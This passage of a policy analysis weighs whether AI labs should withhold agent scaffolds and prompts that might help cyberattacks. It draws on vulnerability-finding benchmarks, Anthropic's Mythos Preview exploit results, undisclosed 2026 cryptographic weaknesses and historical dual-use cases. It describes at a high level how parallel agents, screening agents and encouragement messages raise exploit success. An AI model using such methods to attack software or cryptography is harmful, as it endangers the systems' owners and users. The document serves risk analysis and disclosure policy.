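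Kang and colleagues found that the agents' own summaries sometimes declared a goal impossible. DeepSeek later reached the goal in 10.6% of runs with such a verdict, compared with 21.8% of runs without one. This may be partly because those runs were already going badly, but some of the verdicts were clearly premature. Claude made the same kind of mistake about AES and the zeta function, so a mathematics recipe designed to correct it could also help with exploitation. However, the basic remedy is already public, since ExploitBench included an automatic message telling agents to carry on.

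### What scaffolds add to the search for flaws

Other studies measure scaffolds built for security. They give a rough idea of how much a recipe can add when its designers know the field, which helps in judging a recipe designed without security in mind.

The broadest study, by Galea Curmi and Wilde in October 2026, ran 24 combinations of model and coding agent on a web service whose flaws were not public at the time, so the models were less likely to be recalling published reports. They may still have seen the service's public code in training. Together, the runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them over two runs, and 38 were found by only one model. An attacker or defender can therefore find many more flaws just by using a second model.

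They then varied the prompt and context for four models. The minimal prompt is an instruction to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The security prompt adds a list of vulnerability types and advice on severity and false alarms. The last version also includes a map of how the parts of the program connect and where outside data flows. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

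| Model | Minimal prompt | Security prompt | Security prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the gain from the first column to the last, which is 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5 when flaws are weighted by severity. But that comparison changes both the prompt and the context. The middle column shows that the security prompt helped all four models, and that the code map then helped only Gemma.

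GPT-5.5, ranked the strongest of the four models, found only 8% more flaws with a prompt full of security advice than with a plain request. A mathematics prompt contains no such advice, so it would probably add less to a search of this kind. GLM's large gain looks more worrying, but it may have come partly from working longer, since its runs with the security prompt cost about five times as much as those with the plain request. The figures are approximate because each condition had two runs, and baseline results sometimes shifted by a third between runs.

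*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether security scaffolds still help with new data and new models. An AI repeatedly revised a scaffold based on the scaffold's results on 202 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Ceka and colleagues then froze the best scaffolds and tried them on 430 pairs that the AI had not seen. A pair counted only if the model judged both functions correctly. The frozen scaffolds beat the original by 5.6 to 25.8 percentage points with the model used for tuning, and by 4.7 to 14.7 points with other models. The 14.7-point gain came when a scaffold tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.

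That last result is some evidence against the idea that strong models have little use for a scaffold, but the task was artificial. The model saw one function at a time, with no tools and no access to the rest of the program, so instructions on how to reason had more influence than they would in a normal search. The tuned scaffolds mainly reduced false alarms, and models tended to miss more real flaws as a result. Ceka and colleagues report the best of up to five finalist scaffolds for each test, which probably inflates the results slightly. Their work shows transfer within one narrow security task and does not involve exploitation or any scaffold from outside security.

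### General scaffolds against specialised ones

A general scaffold can match or beat one made for security. In May 2026, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues) compared five scaffolds on 33 challenges from Cybench, a set of security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden piece of text. All five used the same model, alias2-mini.

| Scaffold | Type | Solved | Total cost |
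|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 15 of 33 | $5,122 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 15 of 33 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | Security | 10 of 33 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | General coding agent | 10 of 33 | $970 |
| CAI | Security | 7 of 33 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds sharing findings | Combination | 19 of 33 | $5,480 |

The two best scaffolds were ordinary coding agents. But CAI had a spending cap of $10 per challenge, so its low score may reflect the cap as much as its design.

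The combined system shares findings between scaffolds, much as OpenAI pooled ideas from separate groups of agents on Navier–Stokes. When the same four scaffolds ran side by side without communicating, they solved 17 challenges between them, so sharing findings added two. That gain is too small to establish much, because luck alone will typically move a system's score by about three if it has an even chance on each of 33 challenges. Seven of the eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which developed the model and the CAI scaffold. They chose a mid-range model because a stronger one would have narrowed the differences, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

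The closest thing to a test of transfer is *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026). Furgale and colleagues built a general agent framework and used it for programming, the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. In CyberGym, an agent receives the code and a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. With GPT-5.5 and no internet access, the new framework solved 86.8% of the tasks, compared with 64.9% for Codex. Furgale and colleagues say they gave the framework no security knowledge.

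Much of the 22-point gap may have come from knowing how to submit an answer, which would be less alarming than a gap due only to the design of a general scaffold. Furgale and colleagues wrote software to handle CyberGym's submissions, screen them and repeat successful ones. Codex scored 83.5% when it received instructions on the submission format, although it also had internet access in that test. On a standard programming test, Codex scored 88.7% and the new framework 82.2%, so the framework has no general advantage. Furgale and colleagues did not report a mathematics test, and they built a separate agent for each task.

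### Anthropic's prompts for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected partners because it considered the model's security skills dangerous. It was much more open about the recipe. Carlini and colleagues describe a "simple agentic scaffold" consisting of Claude Code, an isolated copy of the software under test, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. Many agents worked in parallel on different parts of the code, and another agent screened their reports.

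This recipe has the same general parts as the mathematics recipes, including repeated attempts, division of labour and checking by a second agent. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, among them a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

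Carlini and colleagues also compared models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. In another test, with one run on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source software, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and never got further, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets. None of the scaffolds discussed above made as large a difference.

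Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the ability to attack software comes largely with the model, and withholding a prompt while selling the model provides very little protection. But Anthropic did not test Mythos Preview with more elaborate scaffolds for comparison, so nobody can tell how much a better recipe would have improved its performance. Its researchers also built other scaffolds that turned vulnerabilities into exploits without human help, so the one-paragraph prompt was not the only recipe in use.

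### Complete security scaffolds that are already public

The US government has gone further than publishing a prompt. Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, the systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real ones.

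DARPA has since announced that all seven finalists' systems are available as open-source software. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, adds that the organisers would release other competition data so people could experiment with the technology and improve it. According to CyberScoop, Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, told a media briefing that the hope was for developers to use the systems while still writing software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tools are much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos and could help far more organisations.

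The contest rewarded fixing flaws as well as finding them, and its systems don't break into live networks. But attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and these scaffolds do so with tools and knowledge that a mathematics recipe lacks. To help with that part of an attack, a published mathematics recipe would have to improve on free software designed for the job.

### What a direct test would involve

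Researchers could test a mathematics recipe on CyberGym at little cost, but it would be hard to do so without changing the recipe. Huang and Yang's checking loop has all tools switched off, so an agent using it could not run the program it was supposed to break. The examiner is prompted to look for gaps in a proof. Researchers would have to replace that prompt and add tools, and any improvement might then come from their changes rather than from the recipe.

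A recipe like the one behind the zeta-function result would be easier to adapt to security work. Claude Code can already run commands and test software, so a researcher could keep the set-up and change only the problem. But that recipe is mostly a product anyone can buy and some words of encouragement. The mathematics recipes that are easiest to adapt may therefore add the least.

Existing tests that cover several fields don't show how much a mathematics recipe would add to cyber offence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran six models in one simple scaffold on five benchmarks outside security, and ran two security benchmarks under a nearly identical procedure. That design can show how results improve with more computation in each field, but not what a different scaffold would add. Even transfer between security targets is poorly understood. *CyberEvolver* did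 not study it because existing benchmarks group their tasks too coarsely.

Publishing traces raises a separate concern, because a January 2026 paper found that harmless outputs from frontier models can increase open models' harmful abilities.

The recipe's effect is least certain for very large runs. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes, while the combined system on Cybench had four scaffolds. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether the methods that keep thousands of agents productive on a theorem would also keep them productive on an attack. If they did, the recipe would most help attackers who could also pay for the computation.

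## Would withholding keep a recipe from attackers?

Withholding a prompt or scaffold protects people only if attackers can't easily get something as good elsewhere. They can probably match a simple mathematics recipe, since good coding agents are on sale and complete security scaffolds are free. It is less clear whether they could match the recipe for a run with thousands of agents. The protection from withholding that recipe depends on which attackers lack an equivalent, how soon they would find one, and whether they have the model and computing power to use it.

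### Marginal uplift

Suppose a model with a plain prompt breaks into 20% of a set of test systems, and a lab's unpublished scaffold raises that to 40%. Publication would add only 2 percentage points for an attacker whose own scaffold already reaches 38%, but 20 points for an attacker who has only the plain prompt. Secrecy can prevent only these gains, called the marginal uplift, because the well-equipped attacker can reach 38% even if the lab publishes nothing.

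How useful a recipe is to attackers is a poor guide to whether a lab should withhold it. Search engines and networking textbooks are extremely useful to attackers, but hiding one copy of a textbook would protect nobody because attackers could get another. The added help from publication also lasts only until attackers would have worked out an equivalent method themselves. If that would take three months, publication gives them three months' extra use of the method.

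Defenders gain from publication too. A software company that has never built a security scaffold may gain more from a published one than a criminal group that already has its own does. A lab that counts only the attackers' gains will therefore overstate the case for secrecy.

### Which attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. One factor is "counterfactual possession", which is whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by hearing of it from one another. Another is whether they could apply what they read. The marginal uplift from publication is the help it gives attackers beyond what they would have had without it.

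Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. Who falls in that zone depends on what a researcher publishes. An insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while working code helps people who could not have written it. By this reasoning, OpenAI's description of its Navier–Stokes strategy would mostly help a wealthy rival, and a scaffold that runs with one command would help a small criminal group. Anyone with a subscription can copy a prompt, though people used to working with agents could probably write a similar one.

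For defenders, the framework adds three factors: how many people would work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Software flaws are relatively easy to remedy, because companies can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Research on enriching uranium is even less useful to defenders, because a centrifuge design doesn't help them build better bomb shelters.

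Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. That reason is weaker when the fear is that a recipe will be used to break into computers, because vendors can patch the flaws that attackers find. But attackers could keep using the recipe to find new ones.

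The most debatable part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is its rule against defending a publication with the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every lab could make that argument, and all of them would publish.

The rule makes sense for labs that can agree on a common policy, but a lab can't set policy for a foreign rival or an anonymous programmer. If one of them is about to publish the same recipe, withholding it deprives mathematicians of a little knowledge and protects almost nobody. A recipe might stay out of attackers' hands for a year if the whole field withheld it, but for only a few weeks if one lab did.

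The framework is also limited to security. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the other benefits of publishing science, so even showing that a recipe helps attackers more than defenders would not settle whether to withhold it.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types he distinguishes are relevant to what a lab would protect by withholding a recipe.

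A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the most promising, which saves an adversary from searching through them all.

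A scaffold's code is data in this sense, while the plan of splitting agents into groups and pooling their best findings is an idea. OpenAI published the idea behind its Navier–Stokes proof but withheld the data. If a capable attacker needs only the idea, withholding the prompts made no difference, because the idea was already public. If the hard part is getting 10,000 agents to work together, the details OpenAI withheld may be more valuable than the idea.

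Secrecy can create an attention hazard, because trying to conceal something can draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If a lab announced that it was withholding a mathematics prompt because of its value to hackers, they would learn that such prompts were worth looking for. The lab could avoid this by giving no reason, but then nobody outside it could judge whether the reason was good.

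Bostrom distinguishes between hazards posed by enemies, who want to do harm, and hazards that arise when a competitor learns something. A lab has both kinds of reason to keep a recipe secret, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it fears criminals or rival companies.

This account counts only harms, which limits its use as a guide to policy. Bostrom acknowledges that anyone drawing policy conclusions would first have to consider how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits. The definition is also very broad, because almost any useful fact "may" enable someone to cause harm. Calling a prompt an information hazard is therefore only a reason to estimate the marginal uplift.

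### The argument for sharing what agents can do

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued in 2023 that sharing information about what language-model agents can and can't do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. He was advising a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and had to decide how much to publish. The information included the team's tasks, its results, its views on the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

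The main argument was that people handle a risk badly when they underestimate it. Developers who think their models are weak will spend too little on security, and governments respond to abilities they can see. Christiano accepted that publication might speed up AI development, but thought people outside the field would learn the most from it, because those already building the systems knew roughly what the systems could do. He offered a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

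Another argument is that if a better scaffold could make existing models much more capable, and few people are working on one, those models could improve suddenly when investment arrives. Christiano preferred to find such gains early, while models were weaker. The same reasoning applies to security. Scaffold changes more than doubled the model MiMo's exploitation score, so a defender who had tested it without them would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

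Christiano also thought that agents built from steps people can read would be safer than models trained end to end to produce results. A critic replied that developers would probably train agents end to end on long tasks, which would make them hard to audit. The critic still favoured sharing information about capabilities. Another commenter thought the first question was what people would try anyway, but noted that nobody reliably knows this in advance. Others have objected more generally that detailed disclosures point rivals towards the right research and help them raise money.

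Parts of Christiano's argument apply poorly to mathematics recipes. He mainly weighed the harm of faster progress towards systems that escape human control, and a guess about that harm is of little use in judging the risk of cyberattacks. A lab can also often separate its results from its recipe. It could report what its agents solved, how often they failed and what the attempts cost, while keeping the scaffold private. Christiano's argument is therefore strong support for publishing attempt counts but weaker support for publishing code.

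### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI tested secrecy in practice at the end of 2026. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secrets over the internet without first meeting to agree on a key. It relies on certain mathematical problems taking too long to solve. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and another family of systems uses elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum systems based on other mathematics.

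On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that some post-quantum systems rely on. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack, which needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the work concerned two post-quantum algorithms, one of them the standard ML-KEM. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

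Two days later, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed (NSA, 2026). The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), that the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

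The public didn't know which companies had found what. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. On Thursday the Financial Times reported that the two labs were behind the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cyber security agency, who confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and said it posed no immediate threat.

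Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their role in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

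The two companies also said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies brought their own move to post-quantum systems forward to the first half of 2027.

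They did not say whether "methods" meant the mathematics of the attack, the prompts and scaffolds that led to it, or both. Neither they nor the government named the affected algorithms. Johnson notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings break those algorithms completely or only weaken assumptions behind them.

### Is mathematics a benign field?

Anthropic and OpenAI located the weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics", so a mathematical result can itself be dangerous. This did not surprise people who follow cryptography. In the 1980s, the NSA reviewed some cryptography papers before publication. On 9 September, the day after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. By October, the cryptographer Matthew Green had predicted that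 AI might vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier (2026) was more optimistic in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins.

Most theorems remain harmless. Knowing that an idealised fluid can develop a singularity doesn't help anyone read a bank's messages. It is more accurate to call a particular result benign than the whole field, and a lab can usually tell which results affect systems in use.

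A recipe that produces a harmless result could also find harmful ones. Anthropic's July work on the AES cipher resembled its zeta-function run a month later, and the company keeps the lattice papers in its public repository of formal mathematics. If the labs found the December weaknesses with a similar set-up, a published mathematics recipe might help someone with a comparable model find them again. The labs have not said how they found the weaknesses, so this is only a possibility. But it is a more direct danger than someone using a mathematics scaffold to find bugs in a browser, because the recipe would not have to work in a different field.

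Anthropic seems to decide what to publish by the consequences of each finding, not by whether the work is mathematics or security. It published prompts for attacking ciphers in July and the lattice papers in November, when neither set of findings threatened systems in use. It withheld its methods in December, when some systems were affected. Applying the same test to a recipe would be much harder, because a lab would have to consider results that nobody has obtained yet.

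### Does secrecy buy time?

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence that secrecy at one lab would not have contained such knowledge for long. It is weaker evidence that attackers would have found them too, because these labs have two of the strongest sets of unreleased models and were deliberately testing them on cryptography. It is also unclear whether both labs found the same weakness.

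The time between the two discoveries would help measure how quickly others catch up, but that is part of what the labs are withholding. They may have thought adversaries could use a date to work out how much work was involved. Outsiders also can't assume nobody else has found the weaknesses, since an intelligence agency that had found them would be unlikely to announce it.

The number of groups able to search for a weakness greatly affects how soon one of them finds it. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of finding it in any month. With two groups, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is about 10%, and the average wait is about ten months. With ten groups, the chance is about 40% and the average wait is about two and a half months. When a lab starts selling a strong model, the number of groups able to search may rise suddenly.

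The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the labs' statement. Goldwasser wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of labs, but called responsible disclosure essential where a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess it and respond. Goldwasser distinguished caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing down research itself, which the essay opposes.

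Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay to support continuing their research, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding limits on what they may study. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and would benefit from greater demand for cryptography. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and cryptographers usually gain confidence in ciphers through open attempts to break them.

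A delay is worth having if defenders can use it, and here they could because replacement systems already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, about seven months after their statement. Secrecy that lasted until then would protect their future traffic.

Past traffic is different because new cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Keeping the attack secret can protect those messages for a while, which helps if they stop being sensitive before the method becomes known.

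Withholding a mathematics recipe gives defenders a less useful delay, because they have no replacement system to install and no particular flaw to repair. They would benefit only if they used the time to run the recipe on their own software or to prepare for stronger attacks in general. If a lab withholds the recipe from everyone, defenders can't run it, and they may not know they need to prepare.

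### News of success

The labs concealed the algorithms, but some of the secret got out within hours of the NSA's warning. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince then told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Neither the labs nor the government confirmed this, but an adversary deciding where to look would take it seriously.

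The leak is hard to blame on carelessness alone. People had to know which systems to replace, and adversaries would also learn something from any warning clear enough to prompt action. When officials and companies said less, rumours spread. Johnson describes fears online that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

A lab that announces a theorem faces a milder form of the same problem. Once the theorem is announced, everyone knows that a model can prove it, which removes much of the risk of trying to repeat the result. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that someone else had succeeded. A lab that wanted to conceal what its model can do would have to withhold the theorem as well as the recipe.

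News that a weakness exists may be unusually useful to people who work with AI, because models sometimes stop working on problems they could solve. Someone who has heard the news can truthfully tell a model that the weakness exists and ask it to keep looking. No study has isolated the effect of such a message, but if it works as well as general encouragement, the news would replace part of the prompt that the lab withheld.

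An adversary who knows only that an attack exists has to search every public-key system for it, which is harder than starting with the algorithm and the line of attack. Withholding those details in December probably delayed some people, though nobody can yet tell by how long.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple product shows how the different considerations fit together. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let *g* be the proportion by which a scaffold increases what an attacker achieves in a month, *s* the share of capable attackers who lack an equivalent, and *m* the number of months until they would find one. The average uplift from publication is

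*U* = *g* × *s* × *m*.

*U* is in months of an attacker's ordinary output, averaged over all capable attackers. With a gain of 10%, a share of 30% and a delay of three months, *U* = 0.10 × 0.30 × 3 = 0.09 months, or 2.7 days. Publication would then help the average capable attacker as much as 2.7 extra days of work at the old rate. The table changes one input at a time and counts 30 days to the month.

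| Change | Gain | Share lacking an equivalent | Months until rediscovery | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 30% | 3 | 2.7 days |
| Small gain | 2% | 30% | 3 | 0.5 days |
| Large gain | 100% | 30% | 3 | 27 days |
| Few lack an equivalent | 10% | 10% | 3 | 0.9 days |
| Most lack an equivalent | 10% | 90% | 3 | 8.1 days |
| Quick rediscovery | 10% | 30% | 1 | 0.9 days |
| Slow rediscovery | 10% | 30% | 12 | 10.8 days |

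Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most. That is the gain, which varies by a factor of 50, compared with 12 for the delay and 9 for the share. The ranges for the delay and the share are guesses, but the range for the gain has some basis in experiments. Even security advice in the prompt added only 8% for GPT-5.5, whereas the changes to MiMo's scaffold roughly doubled its score.

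Step-by-step prompting is one relevant precedent for how long withholding might delay attackers. According to Christiano, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, when far fewer people were experimenting with language models. A short prompt is probably similarly easy to rediscover. A system for coordinating thousands of agents might take much longer, because few people can afford the experiments.

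If researchers ran a mathematics recipe on a security benchmark and found a gain of about 10%, the delay would become the most important unknown, and the rule against counting other people's publications would also matter. A lab that expects a rival to publish in three months gets 2.7 days from the starting values. If it instead assumes that every lab stays silent and that attackers would need a year, it gets 10.8 days.

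Attackers also have the most reason to look for methods that make a large difference, so fewer of them are likely to lack such a method for long. The changes that helped MiMo most were simple ones that many people could think of. A method is worrying if it produces a large gain, is hard to invent and is cheap to run. None of the published mathematics recipes clearly fits that description.

The estimate leaves out how many capable attackers there are and how much damage each can do. A small average uplift could still be serious if one attacker used it against a power grid. The estimate also leaves out defenders. If 60% of them lacked an equivalent and the other inputs stayed the same, their average uplift would be 5.4 days, twice the attackers'. But the defenders' gain doesn't simply offset the attackers', because an attacker may need only one flaw.

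### Strong models and computing power

The estimate counts attackers as capable only if they can use a recipe, and lack of access to a strong model may stop more people than not knowing the recipe does. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, the gap between two of its own models was far larger than any gap studies have found between scaffolds. In December, the two labs tightened security around their models and added safeguards against cryptographic attacks. These measures also hinder attackers who come up with a recipe themselves, which withholding a prompt does not.

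A lab that publishes a recipe for an unreleased model can't count on comparable models staying out of attackers' reach for long. In September the NSA (2026), with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, warned that companies based in China were using distillation to imitate American frontier models on an industrial scale.

The cost of computing power excludes a different group of attackers. The Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars, so most criminals couldn't afford to copy it directly, but a government could. Anthropic's two cipher results cost about $100,000 each, which a large criminal group could afford.

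For an attacker with money, a recipe may be worth little more than the computation it saves. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 20 to 10. At $20 an attempt, roughly the cost of each run in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the recipe saves $200, which would hardly matter to the attacker. At $100,000 an attempt, it saves $1 million, which might determine whether the attack happens. Secrecy would most hinder attackers who have a strong enough model but can afford only a few expensive attempts.

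## What do earlier dual-use cases show?

Researchers in other fields have already had to decide whether to publish work that might help someone do harm. Four cases are well documented: cryptography papers that the NSA reviewed in the early 1980s, two studies of bird flu in 2011, OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and a 2025 study of AI-designed proteins. These cases are evidence of how hard it is to keep part of a piece of research secret, who ends up deciding, and how long the decision lasts. They can't show how much harm secrecy prevented, because nobody can rerun them with the opposite decision.

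### The NSA and cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption schemes. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the conflict began in 1977, when the IEEE, an engineers' society, received a letter warning that presenting certain papers at a symposium might break arms-export law. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on personal initiative.

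In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist who had invented an encryption device, not to disclose how it worked. Violating the order could mean a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, end date or means of appeal, and it withdrew the order within months, after protests.

In 1980 the NSA objected to two grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF) because it thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption. The NSF funded both projects, but Adleman had to allow officials up to 60 days to review any result that might need to be classified.

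That year the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a voluntary trial, which began in 1981. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the outcome.

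Davida, the group's only dissenting member, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and all parties were satisfied with how those concerns were resolved. The scheme therefore burdened researchers very little. This record is weaker evidence that the scheme protected anything, because an author who expected objections could choose not to submit a paper. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through.

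Wallerstein gives three reasons why the scheme might not suit other fields: cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year; the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself; and few papers caused problems. AI-generated mathematics differs on the first point, since OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day. Reviewing recipes might be less work than reviewing papers, though, because most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and a reviewer would have had to read a standard prompt only once.

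The case also shows the danger of counting only what adversaries gain. Wallerstein noted that American businesses increasingly depended on electronic communications and would need strong encryption to protect their data, so too much secrecy could damage national security. RSA later helped provide that protection.

### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. That year, two teams modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

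The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both H5N1 papers before publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

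In December 2011 the government passed this advice to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it. The journals held the papers back. The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January flu researchers agreed to pause related experiments for 60 days, but Zielinska's *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium?* reports that the pause lasted about a year.

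The plan to share the details selectively soon proved hard to carry out. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people, including some from countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security, but could not find a practical way to share the details with flu laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Someone would have to decide who qualified, run the system, and make it fit the laws of many countries. Some participants also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because neither team had used new methods. The group concluded that publishing shortened papers was "not viable" in this case, though a system for selective sharing might be useful in future.

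The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now believed that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also had new evidence that knowing the mutations might help people monitor wild viruses, and feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation.

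The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to someone planning an attack. They doubted it would bring benefits soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and monitoring systems could not yet detect a highly transmissible virus in time. Too much attention to the laboratory mutations might also distract monitors from more important ones.

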